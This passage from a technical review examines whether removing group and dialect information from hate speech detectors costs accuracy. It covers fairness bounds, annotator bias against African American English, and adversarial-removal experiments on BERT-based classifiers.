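Adversarial training usually leaves some group information behind, and this weakens the bound. For any region of the vector space, compare the share of one group's vectors inside it with the share of the other's. The largest such difference is the total variation distance, d. Zhao and Gordon proved that

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − d

If the groups are equally large, the best possible probe has an accuracy of (1 + d) ÷ 2, where d is the distance, so a probe with 60% accuracy shows that d is at least 0.20. In the example with base rates of 30% and 10%, that much leakage reduces the minimum error to zero. Elazar and Goldberg found leakage of roughly this size when they probed models after adversarial training.

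A perfect detector in this example must leak this much group information. Its vectors separate hateful posts from harmless ones, so a probe that guesses "group A" for every hateful post and "group B" for every harmless one is right 60% of the time. Requiring a probe accuracy of 50% therefore rules out a perfect detector.

The bound also holds with the difference between the groups' flagged shares in place of d, so it is easy to apply to published results. *WILDS* reports accuracy by group for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to balance its losses on toxic and non-toxic comments. Those figures imply that the model flagged about 44% of the comments that mention Black people and 13% of those that mention Christians. This 31-point difference exceeds the 22-point difference in base rates, so the model exaggerated a real disparity. Removing group information could shrink the difference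 in flagged shares from 31 points to 22 before the bound required any errors.

Even complete removal need not make this model worse. Its error rates for the two groups were about 25% and 10%, a total of 35 points, which is already well above the bound's minimum of 22. The model's balanced training does make it somewhat less accurate than an ordinary DistilBERT (90.2% overall, compared with 92.2%). But for any imperfect detector, the bound sets a minimum for the total error after removal, not for the increase over the baseline.

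Zhao and Gordon's experiment shows the same thing. They predicted from census records whether people earned at least $50,000 a year, and used an adversary to hide gender. In those records, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned that much. Here ρ is the weight on the adversary, and all figures are percentages or percentage points.

| | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Difference in positive predictions | Minimum sum under the bound |
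|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| ρ = 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| ρ = 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| ρ = 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

Going from no adversary to ρ = 5 removed most of the difference between men and women and raised overall error by 0.9 points. Going from 5 to 50 barely changed the difference but added another 3.5 points of error. The bound rose by only 0.4 points in that second step, so it can't explain the increase. The results agree with the theory, as the paper says, but the error in every row is so far above the minimum that much higher or lower error rates would have agreed with it too.

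### Fairness goals that allow a perfect detector

The bound applies to demographic parity. Equalised odds doesn't conflict with accuracy in the same way. A perfect detector has false positive and false negative rates of zero in every group, so it satisfies equalised odds even if it flags 30% of one group's posts and 10% of another's.

For an imperfect detector with equalised odds, the difference between the flagged shares is

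|q₀ − q₁| = |p₀ − p₁| × |1 − FNR − FPR|

With an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 10% for both groups, the detector flags 31% of group A's posts and 17% of group B's. The difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or the detector flags hateful and harmless posts at the same rate, which would make it useless. So a method that removes all group information can't also achieve equalised odds, except in these two cases.

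Even with equalised odds, a detector's flags can be less reliable in one group than in the other. In the same example, 77% of the flags in group A are correct but only 47% of those in group B, so a moderator who deleted every flagged post would be wrong more often about group B. Zhao and Gordon cite a 2017 theorem by Alexandra Chouldechova, which shows that when base rates differ, an imperfect detector with equalised odds can't make its decisions equally reliable in both groups.

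Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, changed adversarial training to aim for equalised odds. They use two adversaries, one for each label. Applied to hate speech, one adversary would try to identify the group from the vectors of hateful posts only, and the other from the vectors of harmless posts only. The encoder has to hide the group within each label, but it may keep the difference between groups that comes from their base rates. The encoder and the classifier minimise

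B_task − λ (B_hateful + B_harmless)

where each B is a balanced error rate, the sum of a false positive rate and a false negative rate. B_task measures the detector's mistakes about hate, and the other two measure the adversaries' mistakes about the group.

If the hiding succeeds completely, any classifier that uses the vectors satisfies equalised odds. Hateful posts about group A are then as likely to be flagged as hateful posts about group B, and the same holds for harmless posts. The flagged shares can still differ by as much as the base rates do, so the lower bound on error falls to zero. Each group's error rate is a weighted average of the detector's FPR and FNR, so it is at most their sum. A detector with a low balanced error rate is therefore accurate in both groups.

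Zhao and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets, neither of them text. On balanced data it was more accurate than the other methods for learning fair representations. On imbalanced data it was the only one to equalise the groups' error rates, but it was less accurate. The balanced loss probably explains some of the lower accuracy. If 10% of posts are hateful, a missed hateful post counts nine times as much as a wrongly flagged harmless one, so training favours detectors that flag more. Hate speech data are usually imbalanced. The adversary for hateful posts may also have few examples to learn from. In the *WILDS* test set, for example, only 520 toxic comments mention one of the smaller religions.

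Another possible goal is accuracy parity, which requires e₀ and e₁ to be equal. A perfect detector satisfies it too. Zhao and Gordon proved that

|e₀ − e₁| ≤ n₀ + n₁ + d + m

Here n₀ and n₁ are the error rates that remain under each group's best possible rule, for instance because annotators label similar posts inconsistently, and m is how often the two groups' best rules disagree. Removal reduces d. If the labels are also consistent and the best rules rarely disagree, the groups' error rates must be close.

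This guarantee is weaker than it looks because the right-hand side can never be smaller than the difference in base rates. When the groups' vectors have the same distribution, a single rule flags the same share of each group, so any difference in base rates must appear as inconsistency or as disagreement between the best rules. With base rates of 30% and 10%, the theorem can't guarantee a gap in error rates below 20 points. In the census experiment, men's and women's error rates differed by 11.5 points without an adversary and 11.2 points with the strongest one.

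The best rules for detecting hate speech also seem to differ greatly between target groups. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on hate against some identities and found that they struggled with hate against others. The words that marked hate against a group often referred to stereotypes about it or to its history of oppression. If a vector contains no information about the group, a remark that invokes a stereotype about one group may look the same as a harmless remark about another, and no rule can then classify both correctly.

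### Representations meant for reuse

The fairness guarantees so far assume that the detector is used on the same mix of posts that the encoder was trained on. Removing group information is appealing partly because it could be done once, and others could then build any classifier they like on the result. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee fairness for every such classifier if the mix of posts changes.

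Their simplest result concerns demographic parity. Any classifier that flags some posts and passes others must flag some posts about one group and pass some posts about the other. If a test set takes half its posts from each of these two collections, the classifier flags 100% of the posts about one group and 0% of the posts about the other. So a representation can guarantee demographic parity for every mix of posts only if every classifier built on it gives all posts the same answer. Lechner and colleagues prove a similar result for equalised odds.

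These mixes are extreme, and the proofs don't show how much an ordinary change in the data would reduce fairness. But the mix of posts about a group can change quickly after an election or a terrorist attack, and researchers often select training posts in ways that make them differ from a platform's traffic. A detector that passes a fairness check on the original test set may therefore be unfair on new data.

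Their main theorem covers two tasks on the same posts, such as detecting hate and detecting toxicity. Suppose that every hateful post is toxic and that the representation allows perfect detection of both. If every classifier built on it must satisfy equalised odds on both tasks, the hate detector must satisfy equalised odds for toxicity, and the toxicity detector must satisfy it for hate. The hate detector then has to flag the same share of toxic posts in each group, and the toxicity detector has to flag the same share of non-hateful posts. Together these two shares fix the proportions of posts that are hateful, toxic but not hateful, and harmless, so such a representation can exist only if both groups have the same base rates on both tasks.

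This is less of a problem for a platform that trains one detector for one purpose. The theorem requires every possible classifier to be fair, including one built by somebody who wants to discriminate, whereas the platform only needs its own detector to be fair. Lechner and colleagues also point out that in the papers with positive results, the designer had access to the data used to measure fairness. Their theorems mainly undermine claims that a filter or encoder is fair for any later use.

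They also constructed an example with twelve individuals and a yes-or-no feature unrelated to both group and label. Adding the feature to one set of features raised the unfairness of the most accurate classifier from 0 to 1/3, and adding it to another set lowered the unfairness from 1/6 to 0. So we can't tell whether hiding a word will make a detector fairer without considering which other words the detector can still use.

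### When the target is part of the definition

Another reason to expect that removing group information will reduce accuracy is that most definitions of hate speech, like the European Union's, include the target. *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared definitions from researchers and organisations and found that all refer to specific targets. The definitions in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), including those from ChatGPT and Gemini, also describe attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion. In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) argue that this link to a group separates hate speech from other abuse. In their example, "They should lock you up!" is a threat but not hate speech, and it becomes hate speech if the writer adds a slur against a group.

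Tests for detectors use the same principle. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) contrasts "I hate women", which is hateful, with "I hate pizza", which isn't. *HateCheck* (2020), a widely used set of test sentences, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. One of its examples, listed in *Checking HateCheck* (2022), is "Artists are parasites to our society", which is labeled non-hateful because artists aren't a protected group. If a vector hid the target completely, the detector couldn't tell this sentence from one that called Muslims parasites, so it would have to get one of them wrong.

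Zhao and Gordon's bound gives the minimum size of this loss of accuracy. If hate speech is defined as requiring a protected target, no post without one is hateful. If 30% of the posts with a protected target are hateful, hiding whether a post has one makes the error rates on the two groups of posts add up to at least 30 percentage points. The minimum is lower for toxicity, because a comment can be toxic without a protected target.

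Hiding *which* protected group a post is about may reduce accuracy much less. If a definition of hate speech treats all protected groups alike, replacing one group with another in an otherwise identical sentence shouldn't change the label. This supports the kind of selective hiding that Schäfer and colleagues use. But if the hiding is complete, differences in base rates between the protected groups can still reduce accuracy.

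Some definitions of hate speech treat groups differently. Khurana and colleagues let researchers decide whether attacks on a dominant group count always, never, or only when they are severe, such as calls for violence. They also note that Belgian law protects groups defined by language, but Dutch law doesn't. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), an evaluation of moderation models, uses each dataset's own definition, and one of these requires the target to be vulnerable, marginalised or discriminated against. Under that definition, the same insult can be hateful about one ethnic group and not about another, so a detector needs information about which group is targeted.

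The available labels make it hard to tell how much of this applies to a given dataset. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) tests a statistical method on Civil Comments, excluding comments that mention several identities of the same kind, such as both men and women. It notes that a toxic comment labelled with an identity need not be an attack on that identity. The base rates in the table above therefore measure how often comments that mention a group are toxic, and the rates of attacks on each group may differ by more or less than these do.

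The definitional argument does not apply to the writer's dialect, which is rarely part of a definition because researchers usually have only the text. Any unavoidable loss of accuracy from hiding dialect must therefore come from differences in base rates. Some of those differences may come from annotators' bias against the dialect, as in DWMW17. The bound assumes the biased labels are correct, so a detector that disagreed with them would appear less accurate even if its decisions were better.

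## Experiments that remove the writer's dialect

Annotators' bias against African American English complicates every measurement of how much accuracy a detector loses when dialect information is removed, because researchers use those annotators' labels both to train the detector and to test it.

### How annotators rate the dialect

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) estimated the dialect of each tweet in DWMW17 and FDCL18 from its words and compared the estimates with the annotators' labels. The probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in DWMW17 and at 0.35 with "abusive" in FDCL18. The correlations with the hate labels were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14, so the bias mainly affects the broader category of offensive language.

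These correlations could mean that the tweets in the dialect were ruder. To test whether annotators misjudge the dialect, Sap and colleagues showed 1,351 tweets to three sets of paid workers. One set saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and the third was told to consider the writer's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the text-only workers said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. The figure was 33.1% for workers who saw the dialect and 30.1% for those told to consider race. Three quarters of the workers were white. Some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily the right ones.

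In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). In the newer *ModelCitizens* labels, non-Black annotators rated posts about Black people as more toxic than Black annotators did.

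Detectors learn the bias from the labels. Sap and colleagues' DWMW17 detector flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English (tweets whose vocabulary is typical of white Americans). Yet its accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Annotators had marked nearly all of the African American English tweets as toxic, so a detector that flagged most of them usually agreed with the labels.

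Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar disparity with much simpler classifiers that only count words and short phrases. They trained one on each of five Twitter datasets. The classifier trained on the DWMW17 dataset labeled 17.3% of tweets by users of African American English as offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets by users of white-aligned English. When they compared only tweets containing the same slur or insult, the disparities mostly shrank but did not disappear. Because these simple classifiers show the problem too, it probably comes from the data rather than the type of encoder.

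### What biased labels do to a measured loss

In an invented example, 40 out of 100 tweets in African American English are abusive, and annotators label those 40 and 20 harmless ones as abusive. An ordinary detector learns to reproduce all the labels, so it flags 60 tweets. After information about the writer's dialect is removed, the detector no longer flags ten of them.

| | Agreement with the labels | True accuracy |
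|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 80% |
| Passes ten harmless tweets with wrong labels | 90% | 90% |
| Passes ten abusive tweets | 90% | 70% |

Either way, the experiment would report a loss of ten percentage points, but in one case the detector has become better and in the other it has become worse. For a choice between two labels, the general relation is

true change = measured change + 2w

where w is the share of test tweets on which the new detector departs from a wrong label that the old one followed, minus the share on which it does the opposite. If measured accuracy falls by 0.9 points, true accuracy has still risen as long as w is above 0.45% of the tweets.

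Wrong labels may well be common enough for that. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, looked for them in FDCL18 by using the language model GPT-3 to rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a detector judged the rewrite of a tweet labeled toxic to be harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on tweets in the dialect, which is more than 1% of all the training labels. In a sample of 50 changes, the researchers agreed with 84% on average. They present the method as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice.

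They then trained a detector on the corrected labels, using RoBERTa-large, a larger variant of BERT. It wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless tweets in African American English, compared with 16.8% for the baseline. Its F1 fell from 92.3 to 91.6 on the original, uncorrected test labels, but Zhou and colleagues warn that a detector can score well on those labels by exploiting their biases. A method that discouraged the detector from relying on dialect, without changing any labels, left F1 at 92.3 and reduced the false positive rate only to 16.1%.

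Biased labels distort some error rates more than others. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses labels that are wrong in only one direction. For dialect, this would mean that annotators mark some harmless tweets in African American English as abusive but never mark an abusive tweet as harmless. A perfect detector passes every tweet they marked harmless, so its measured false positive rate is zero in both dialects. But it also passes the mislabelled tweets, which count as missed abuse, so it appears to miss more abuse in African American English and to violate equalised odds.

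The paper proves that, under certain conditions, training on biased labels still finds the best detector if false positive rates must be equal across groups. Requiring equalised odds or demographic parity doesn't have this effect. Completely removing dialect enforces demographic parity, so the proof doesn't show that removal corrects the labels' bias. It does support using false positive rates to judge experiments on dialect, although a detector can always lower them by flagging less.

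The best evidence on real data comes from schools. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used records of 856 students that included both the students' results and other people's predictions of those results. They trained models on the predictions, which they assumed to be more biased. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the predictions but more accurate when judged against the results. The methods that seemed to offer the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the predictions did worse on the real results. There is no equivalent of exam results for offensiveness, which depends partly on who is judging.

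### An adversary on both sets of tweets

Xia and colleagues trained detectors on DWMW17 and FDCL18 and used an adversary to hide the dialect. Their encoder was a small network called an LSTM, a design older than BERT's. Training had two phases. They first trained the encoder and classifier in the ordinary way until the results stopped improving, so that the encoder picked up everything useful for predicting the labels, including dialect. Then they alternated between training the adversary for two epochs (passes through the data) and training the encoder and classifier for two epochs, for ten rounds. In this phase the encoder and classifier minimised

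α · L_task + (1 − α) · L_hide

where L_hide is the term that pushes the adversary's output towards 0.5. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05. With a large α, the model easily overfitted and its accuracy on validation data (tweets kept aside for such choices) dropped drastically. With α near zero, accuracy fell on the training data too.

The researchers reported the version of each model with the lowest false positive rate on validation data, and chose the baseline the same way. Besides the test sets, they used BROD16, a sample of 20,000 tweets from users of African American English. These tweets have no toxicity labels, so the researchers assumed they were all harmless. As a check, they searched for 20 hate terms and found them in about 2% of the tweets, compared with about 20% in the hate speech datasets.

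| | DWMW17, baseline | DWMW17, adversary | FDCL18, baseline | FDCL18, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.90 | 90.68 | 81.18 | 80.27 |
| Macro-F1 | 75.15 | 76.05 | 66.15 | 66.80 |
| Dialect tweets wrongly called offensive or abusive | 38.27 | 42.59 | 20.94 | 17.69 |
| Dialect tweets wrongly called hateful | 0.70 | 2.06 | 3.23 | 2.60 |
| BROD16 tweets called offensive or abusive | 23.68 | 24.34 | 16.44 | 14.29 |

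Accuracy fell by 1.22 points on DWMW17 and 0.91 on FDCL18, but macro-F1 rose by 0.90 and 0.65. The new detectors probably did better on a rare class, such as hate speech (about 6% of DWMW17 and 5% of FDCL18), and worse on a common one. The paper doesn't report how much the results varied over repeated runs, so differences this small could also be due to chance.

On FDCL18, the adversary lowered the detector's false positive rate on dialect tweets (the share of harmless ones it labeled abusive) by about three percentage points. Sap and colleagues' detector had a rate of 26.0% on the same dataset, five points above Xia and colleagues' baseline, even though the two have the same architecture. Retraining the detector, or choosing a version with few false positives, may therefore affect this rate as much as the adversary does. The results also don't include false positive rates for other dialects,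 so they can't show whether the gap between dialects narrowed.

The false positive rate rose by 4.3 points on DWMW17. Xia and colleagues suspect that the test set is too small to be representative. It has only 49 harmless dialect tweets, so the rise amounts to about two tweets. But the DWMW17 detector also showed no improvement when tested on the 20,000 tweets of BROD16, so the size of the test set can't be the whole explanation.

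Differences in how the training data were collected may explain why removal worked better on FDCL18 than on DWMW17. DWMW17's creators found their tweets by searching for terms from a list of hate speech vocabulary, so harmless tweets in the dialect had little chance of being included. FDCL18's creators started from a random sample and then added tweets likely to be abusive. *How to be fair?* (2024) distinguishes such selection bias from bias in the labels, and describes an experiment in which Wick and colleagues added growing amounts of each to a dataset. They argued that the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy is false, but acknowledged that every fairness method they tried failed under selection bias except a semi-supervised one, which also learned from unlabelled examples. If the same holds for tweets, removal would be expected to work less well on DWMW17.

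Xia and colleagues also tracked the detectors during training. The adversary's accuracy at recognising the dialect fell by only 2 to 10 points. Detection accuracy dropped sharply after six epochs of adversarial training on DWMW17 and eight on FDCL18. They concluded that dialect information can't be removed completely without harming detection. That may be true, but unstable training could also have caused the drop, especially with so much weight on hiding the dialect. Using several adversaries hid the dialect better but didn't consistently lower the false positive rate.

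### The same method with RoBERTa

Iftimie and Zinn (2020) tried the method on a stronger encoder in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, which they wrote in December 2020 and posted in 2025. They compared Xia and colleagues' alternating method with gradient reversal on FDCL18.

They also compared two training sets. In both, they discarded white-aligned tweets until the two dialects were equally common. In the skewed set, each dialect kept roughly its original mix of labels, so tweets in African American English were more often labeled abusive. In the balanced set, both dialects had the same mix of labels. The test set kept its original make-up.

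The last column of the table adds up three differences between the dialects: how often the detector labels tweets as abusive, how often it correctly labels abusive tweets, and how often it correctly labels normal ones.

| Training set | Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | 80.1 | 66.9 | 0.31 |
| Skewed | Alternating | 81.4 | 66.9 | 0.31 |
| Skewed | Gradient reversal | 80.8 | 66.5 | 0.29 |
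| Balanced | None | 77.7 | 62.8 | 0.31 |
| Balanced | Alternating | 77.0 | 65.3 | about 0.25 |
| Balanced | Gradient reversal | 74.9 | 65.3 | about 0.25 |

On the skewed data, accuracy seems to have risen slightly while the disparity stayed nearly the same. But the rise is doubtful, because the paper's appendix gives the baseline's accuracy as 81.4%, which would mean there was no improvement.

On the balanced data, the disparity shrank, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points with the alternating method and 2.8 points with gradient reversal. Macro-F1 again moved in the opposite direction, rising by 2.5 points with both methods.

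Balancing the data had already lowered performance by 2.4 points before any removal. Part of that drop may come from having fewer suitable training examples. Another part probably arises because dialect still helps to predict the labels in the test set, and a detector trained on balanced data can't exploit it. A study that measures the effect of removal only against a balanced baseline leaves this drop out. Compared with the skewed baseline, the total drop was 3.1 points for the alternating method and 5.2 for gradient reversal.

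Although the disparity shrank, the effects on users of African American English were mixed. The detector wrongly called fewer of their tweets abusive (8.6% with either method, down from 10.7%) but more of them hateful (4.4% with the alternating method and 3.4% with gradient reversal, up from 1.5%). It also wrongly called more white-aligned tweets hateful, which helped to reduce the disparity. When Iftimie and Zinn merged the four labels into two, abusive or not, accuracy hardly changed and neither method produced the same gains.

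The experiments also tested how well a classifier could recognise the dialect from each encoder's output. On the skewed data, its accuracy was 83.0% for the baseline, 26.6% after the alternating method and 24.6% after gradient reversal. With only two dialects, flipping the classifier's answers in the last two cases would make it right about three quarters of the time, so the low figures don't show that the dialect was removed.

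The 83.0% is misleading too, because about 83% of the test tweets are white-aligned, so a classifier could score that much by always answering "white-aligned". Balanced accuracy across the two dialects is a better measure, and guessing scores 50% on it. The baseline's classifier scored 52.3% on this measure, while the classifiers after removal would score 71.7% and 74.3% if their answers were flipped. On the balanced data, flipping gives 71.9% after gradient reversal, about the same as the baseline's 72.5%. Among the removal results, only the alternating method on balanced data came close to chance, at 47.1%.

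The alternating method's target of 0.5 should have prevented such reversed answers, but accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 an output falls. If the outputs are all very close to 0.5 but mostly on the wrong side, the adversary's accuracy is low even though the dialect is still easy to recover. The researchers would have needed a new probe to show that the dialect information had been removed.

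### Removal that can be switched off

Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022) did train new probes, in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*. Their main aim was to make removal reversible. They stored the changes that remove dialect information in a subnetwork, a small set of numbers to add to the encoder's weights. Adding them hides the dialect, and leaving them out restores the original detector. This is useful if the operator wants to use dialect information for some posts but not others.

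The researchers trained the subnetwork to keep the detector accurate, prevent an adversary from recognising the dialect, and change as few weights as possible. They capped the changes at 1% of BERT's weights. For dialect, one version changed only 0.18%, mostly in the upper layers. They trained the subnetwork either alongside the detector or afterwards, with the finished detector frozen.

The experiment used about 62,000 tweets from FDCL18. The training data repeats tweets so that both dialects are equally common within each label, so the comparison probably leaves out any harm done by balancing. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. Probe accuracy is again balanced across the two dialects.

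| BERT detector | Task accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 82.0 (0.4) | 93.0 (0.4) |
| Adversary, all weights trained | 81.9 (0.7) | 84.5 (3.9) |
| Subnetwork trained alongside | 81.2 (0.6) | 75.4 (3.7) |
| Subnetwork trained afterwards | 81.3 (0.2) | 66.0 (1.2) |

The subnetwork trained afterwards removed much of the dialect information and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Standard adversarial training barely lowered accuracy but removed much less of the information. These differences in accuracy are hardly larger than the variation between runs, so the true loss could be close to zero or somewhat above one point. With a much smaller version of BERT, standard adversarial training reduced accuracy more, from 82.1% to 80.0%, while probe accuracy fell from 90.3% to 73.7%.

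*Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (2023) uses small added layers called adapters to remove group information. It includes a similar test on FDCL18, in which standard adversarial training reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.8% to 84.2% and the probe's from 95.9% to 73.0%. The two papers' baseline accuracies for BERT differ by 2.8 points on nearly the same data, which is several times the accuracy BERT lost with adversarial training in either paper.

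Both papers also tried a method called INLP, which repeatedly finds a direction in the vectors that reveals the group and removes the vectors' component along it. The detector's accuracy was only 71.6%, about ten points below Hauzenberger and colleagues' baseline. Hauzenberger and colleagues report a probe accuracy of 50.2%, which would be almost complete removal. The adapter paper gives the same task accuracy but a probe accuracy of 69.9%. Since both papers describe the same kind of probe, it is unclear how much dialect information INLP removed. The main classifier was also simpler than in the other detectors, which may explain part of the loss in task accuracy.

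Both papers' figures show that a detector can lose much of its dialect information with little drop in accuracy. Neither paper reports error rates by dialect, so it is unclear whether the errors became more even across dialects.

### Research since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on a current large language model, but recent studies show that dialect still affects models on related tasks. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested programs that detect emotions in text. One of them, SpanEmo, had a false positive rate of 25% on texts with few features of African American English and 60% on texts with many. The best models in the study tended to falsely detect anger and disgust in texts in the dialect, which resembles the bias of hate speech detectors.

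*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six language models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, far more than BERT has. The models gave a tweet in African American English and its Standard American English translation different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of cases, though imperfect translations may account for some of these. The models also tended to continue text in Standard American English even when it was written in African American English.

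The paper adds information about the dialect to the model instead of removing it. To find a direction that represents African American English, it averages the difference between a model's internal vectors for 7,000 pairs of tweets, one in each dialect. It then adds this direction at four layers while the model runs, without retraining it. This made the models more likely to continue in the writer's own dialect and outperformed prompting and fine-tuning. The paper criticizes earlier methods that translate the input into Standard American English because they erase the dialect instead of correcting the bias against it. It didn't test hate speech detection, so it is unknown whether a detector that keeps the dialect in this way would wrongly flag fewer posts as hate speech.

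## Experiments that remove the identity of the group discussed

Most definitions of hate speech require a target, so hiding the group under discussion seems more likely to lower accuracy than hiding the writer's dialect, which a detector can in principle ignore. Schäfer and colleagues tried to avoid this by hiding which group a comment mentions while still showing that it mentions one, and they found almost no loss. Studies that delete or mask the names of groups have found changes in F1 ranging from a loss of nine points to a gain of about one.

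### Hiding the target at three levels

Schäfer and colleagues used the identity labels in Civil Comments at three levels: whether a comment mentions any identity (occurrence), which kinds it mentions, such as religion (class), and which of the 24 specific identities it mentions (identity).

They trained BERT on 100,000 comments and put four single-layer classifiers on top of its encoder, one for toxicity and one for each level. Each training step changes the encoder's parameters θ as follows:

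θ ← θ − η (∂J_tox/∂θ − λ₁ ∂J_occurrence/∂θ − λ₂ ∂J_class/∂θ − λ₃ ∂J_identity/∂θ)

Here η is the step size and each J is the loss of one classifier. A positive λ hides a level and a negative λ reveals it. When λ is zero, the classifier for that level still learns to predict its labels but has no effect on the encoder. In the baseline, all three λ values are zero, so the extra classifiers measure what an ordinary toxicity encoder contains.

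The table gives F1 for the toxic class and an average F1 over the 24 identities. The last row is for the comparison model that masks 751 words.

| Detector | λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ | Toxicity F1 | Identity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0, 0, 0 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Hides occurrence | 1, –, – | 0.63 | – |
| Hides identity | –, –, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Reveals occurrence, hides class and identity | −1, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
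| Reveals occurrence and class, hides identity | −1, −1, 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Reveals all three levels | −1, −1, −1 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Masks 751 words | 0, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

Toxicity F1 stayed within 0.01 of the baseline with every adversary, while masking lowered it by 0.09. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that removing specific identities doesn't harm toxicity detection.

Training the encoder to reveal all three levels didn't help either, so on these data the detector seems to need little explicit information about the target. Many toxic comments mention no group. The researchers suspect that the target matters more for telling hate speech from other offensive language, and recommend repeating the experiment on data that separate the two.

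### How much identity information disappeared

An adversary that removes no identity information should not reduce accuracy either, so the meaning of the result depends on how much the encoder lost. Identity F1 fell only from 0.07 to 0.05, and even 0.07 is close to what guessing would achieve. Given the number of test comments about each identity, a classifier that answered "yes" to all 24 identity questions for every comment would score about 0.04. The baseline's F1 for occurrence, meaning whether a comment mentions any identity, was 0.59. Always answering "yes" would also score 0.59 on the development comments, because about 42% of them mention an identity. By this measure, an ordinary toxicity encoder contains almost no information about the target, so the adversaries had hardly anything to remove.

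The measure probably misses a lot of group information. The baseline wrongly flagged the comment "And I bet Donnie has a black friend, too", and LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a decision, attributed the mistake to the word "black". The encoder was evidently using the names of groups, even though a single-layer classifier could barely predict the groups from its vectors. The researchers also didn't train new probes on the finished encoders.

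Stronger adversaries lowered identity F1 to between 0.01 and 0.03, while toxicity F1 stayed between 0.62 and 0.64. This is better evidence than the drop from 0.07 to 0.05 that identity can be removed with little loss in toxicity detection, but it has the same weakness, because a classifier that nearly always predicts "no" gets an F1 close to zero whatever the vectors contain. The occurrence F1 of 0.05 for the detector that hides occurrence has this weakness too.

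Two of the detectors with an identity adversary contained more identity information than the baseline. The one that reveals occurrence and class had an identity F1 of 0.24, presumably because knowing that a comment is about religion already narrows down the group. A detector that reveals those two levels but has no identity adversary scored 0.27, so the adversary removed a little of the identity information that the other training had added. The detector that reveals only occurrence scored 0.08 with adversaries and 0.10 without. These detectors may still rely less on particular groups when they judge toxicity, but their small loss of accuracy is weak evidence of how much an ordinary detector would lose if identity information were removed from it.

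The researchers also chose their models in a way that favoured a small loss in performance. When they selected the learning rate, they gave the adversary's score a tenth of the weight of the toxicity score. They picked the values of λ for their main comparison using results on the test set. They trained each model only once, so a difference of 0.01 could be due to chance. By comparison, training the baseline on more than three times as many comments raised its F1 by 0.015.

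The theoretical bound doesn't rule out removing the information here without losing accuracy. Given the base rates in the development data, hiding occurrence completely would force an overall error of at least 3.7%. If the baseline's precision and recall are both 0.64, it misclassifies about 8% of comments, so a detector with no information about occurrence could match it. The experiment shows that weak adversaries reduce accuracy only slightly on Civil Comments. It is still unknown whether a detector could lose all information about the target with an equally small loss of accuracy.

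### Training without religious groups

Schäfer and colleagues wanted a detector that also works for groups it hasn't seen in training. To test for this, they removed from the training data every comment that mentions a religious identity and retrained the detectors. They then measured toxicity F1 separately on the 7,514 test comments that mention a religious identity and on the rest.

| Detector | Other comments | Religious comments |
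|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Hides occurrence | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Hides identity | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Reveals occurrence, hides class and identity | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Reveals occurrence and class, hides identity | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Masks words | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Hiding specific identities raised F1 on religious comments by 0.02 and lowered it by 0.01 on the other comments. The adversary had no examples of religious groups to learn from, so it can't have hidden religion directly. If the gain is real, the encoder must have learned to rely less on the names of groups in general.

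The gain is small for a single run, and training may have been unstable. Hiding occurrence lowered the score on the other comments by 0.07, compared with only 0.01 when the training data included religion. The researchers interpret this detector's poor results as a sign that knowing a target is present helps to detect toxicity. That fits the definition of hate speech, but it doesn't explain why the information would help so much more without religious comments in the training data. A bad training run seems at least as likely an explanation.

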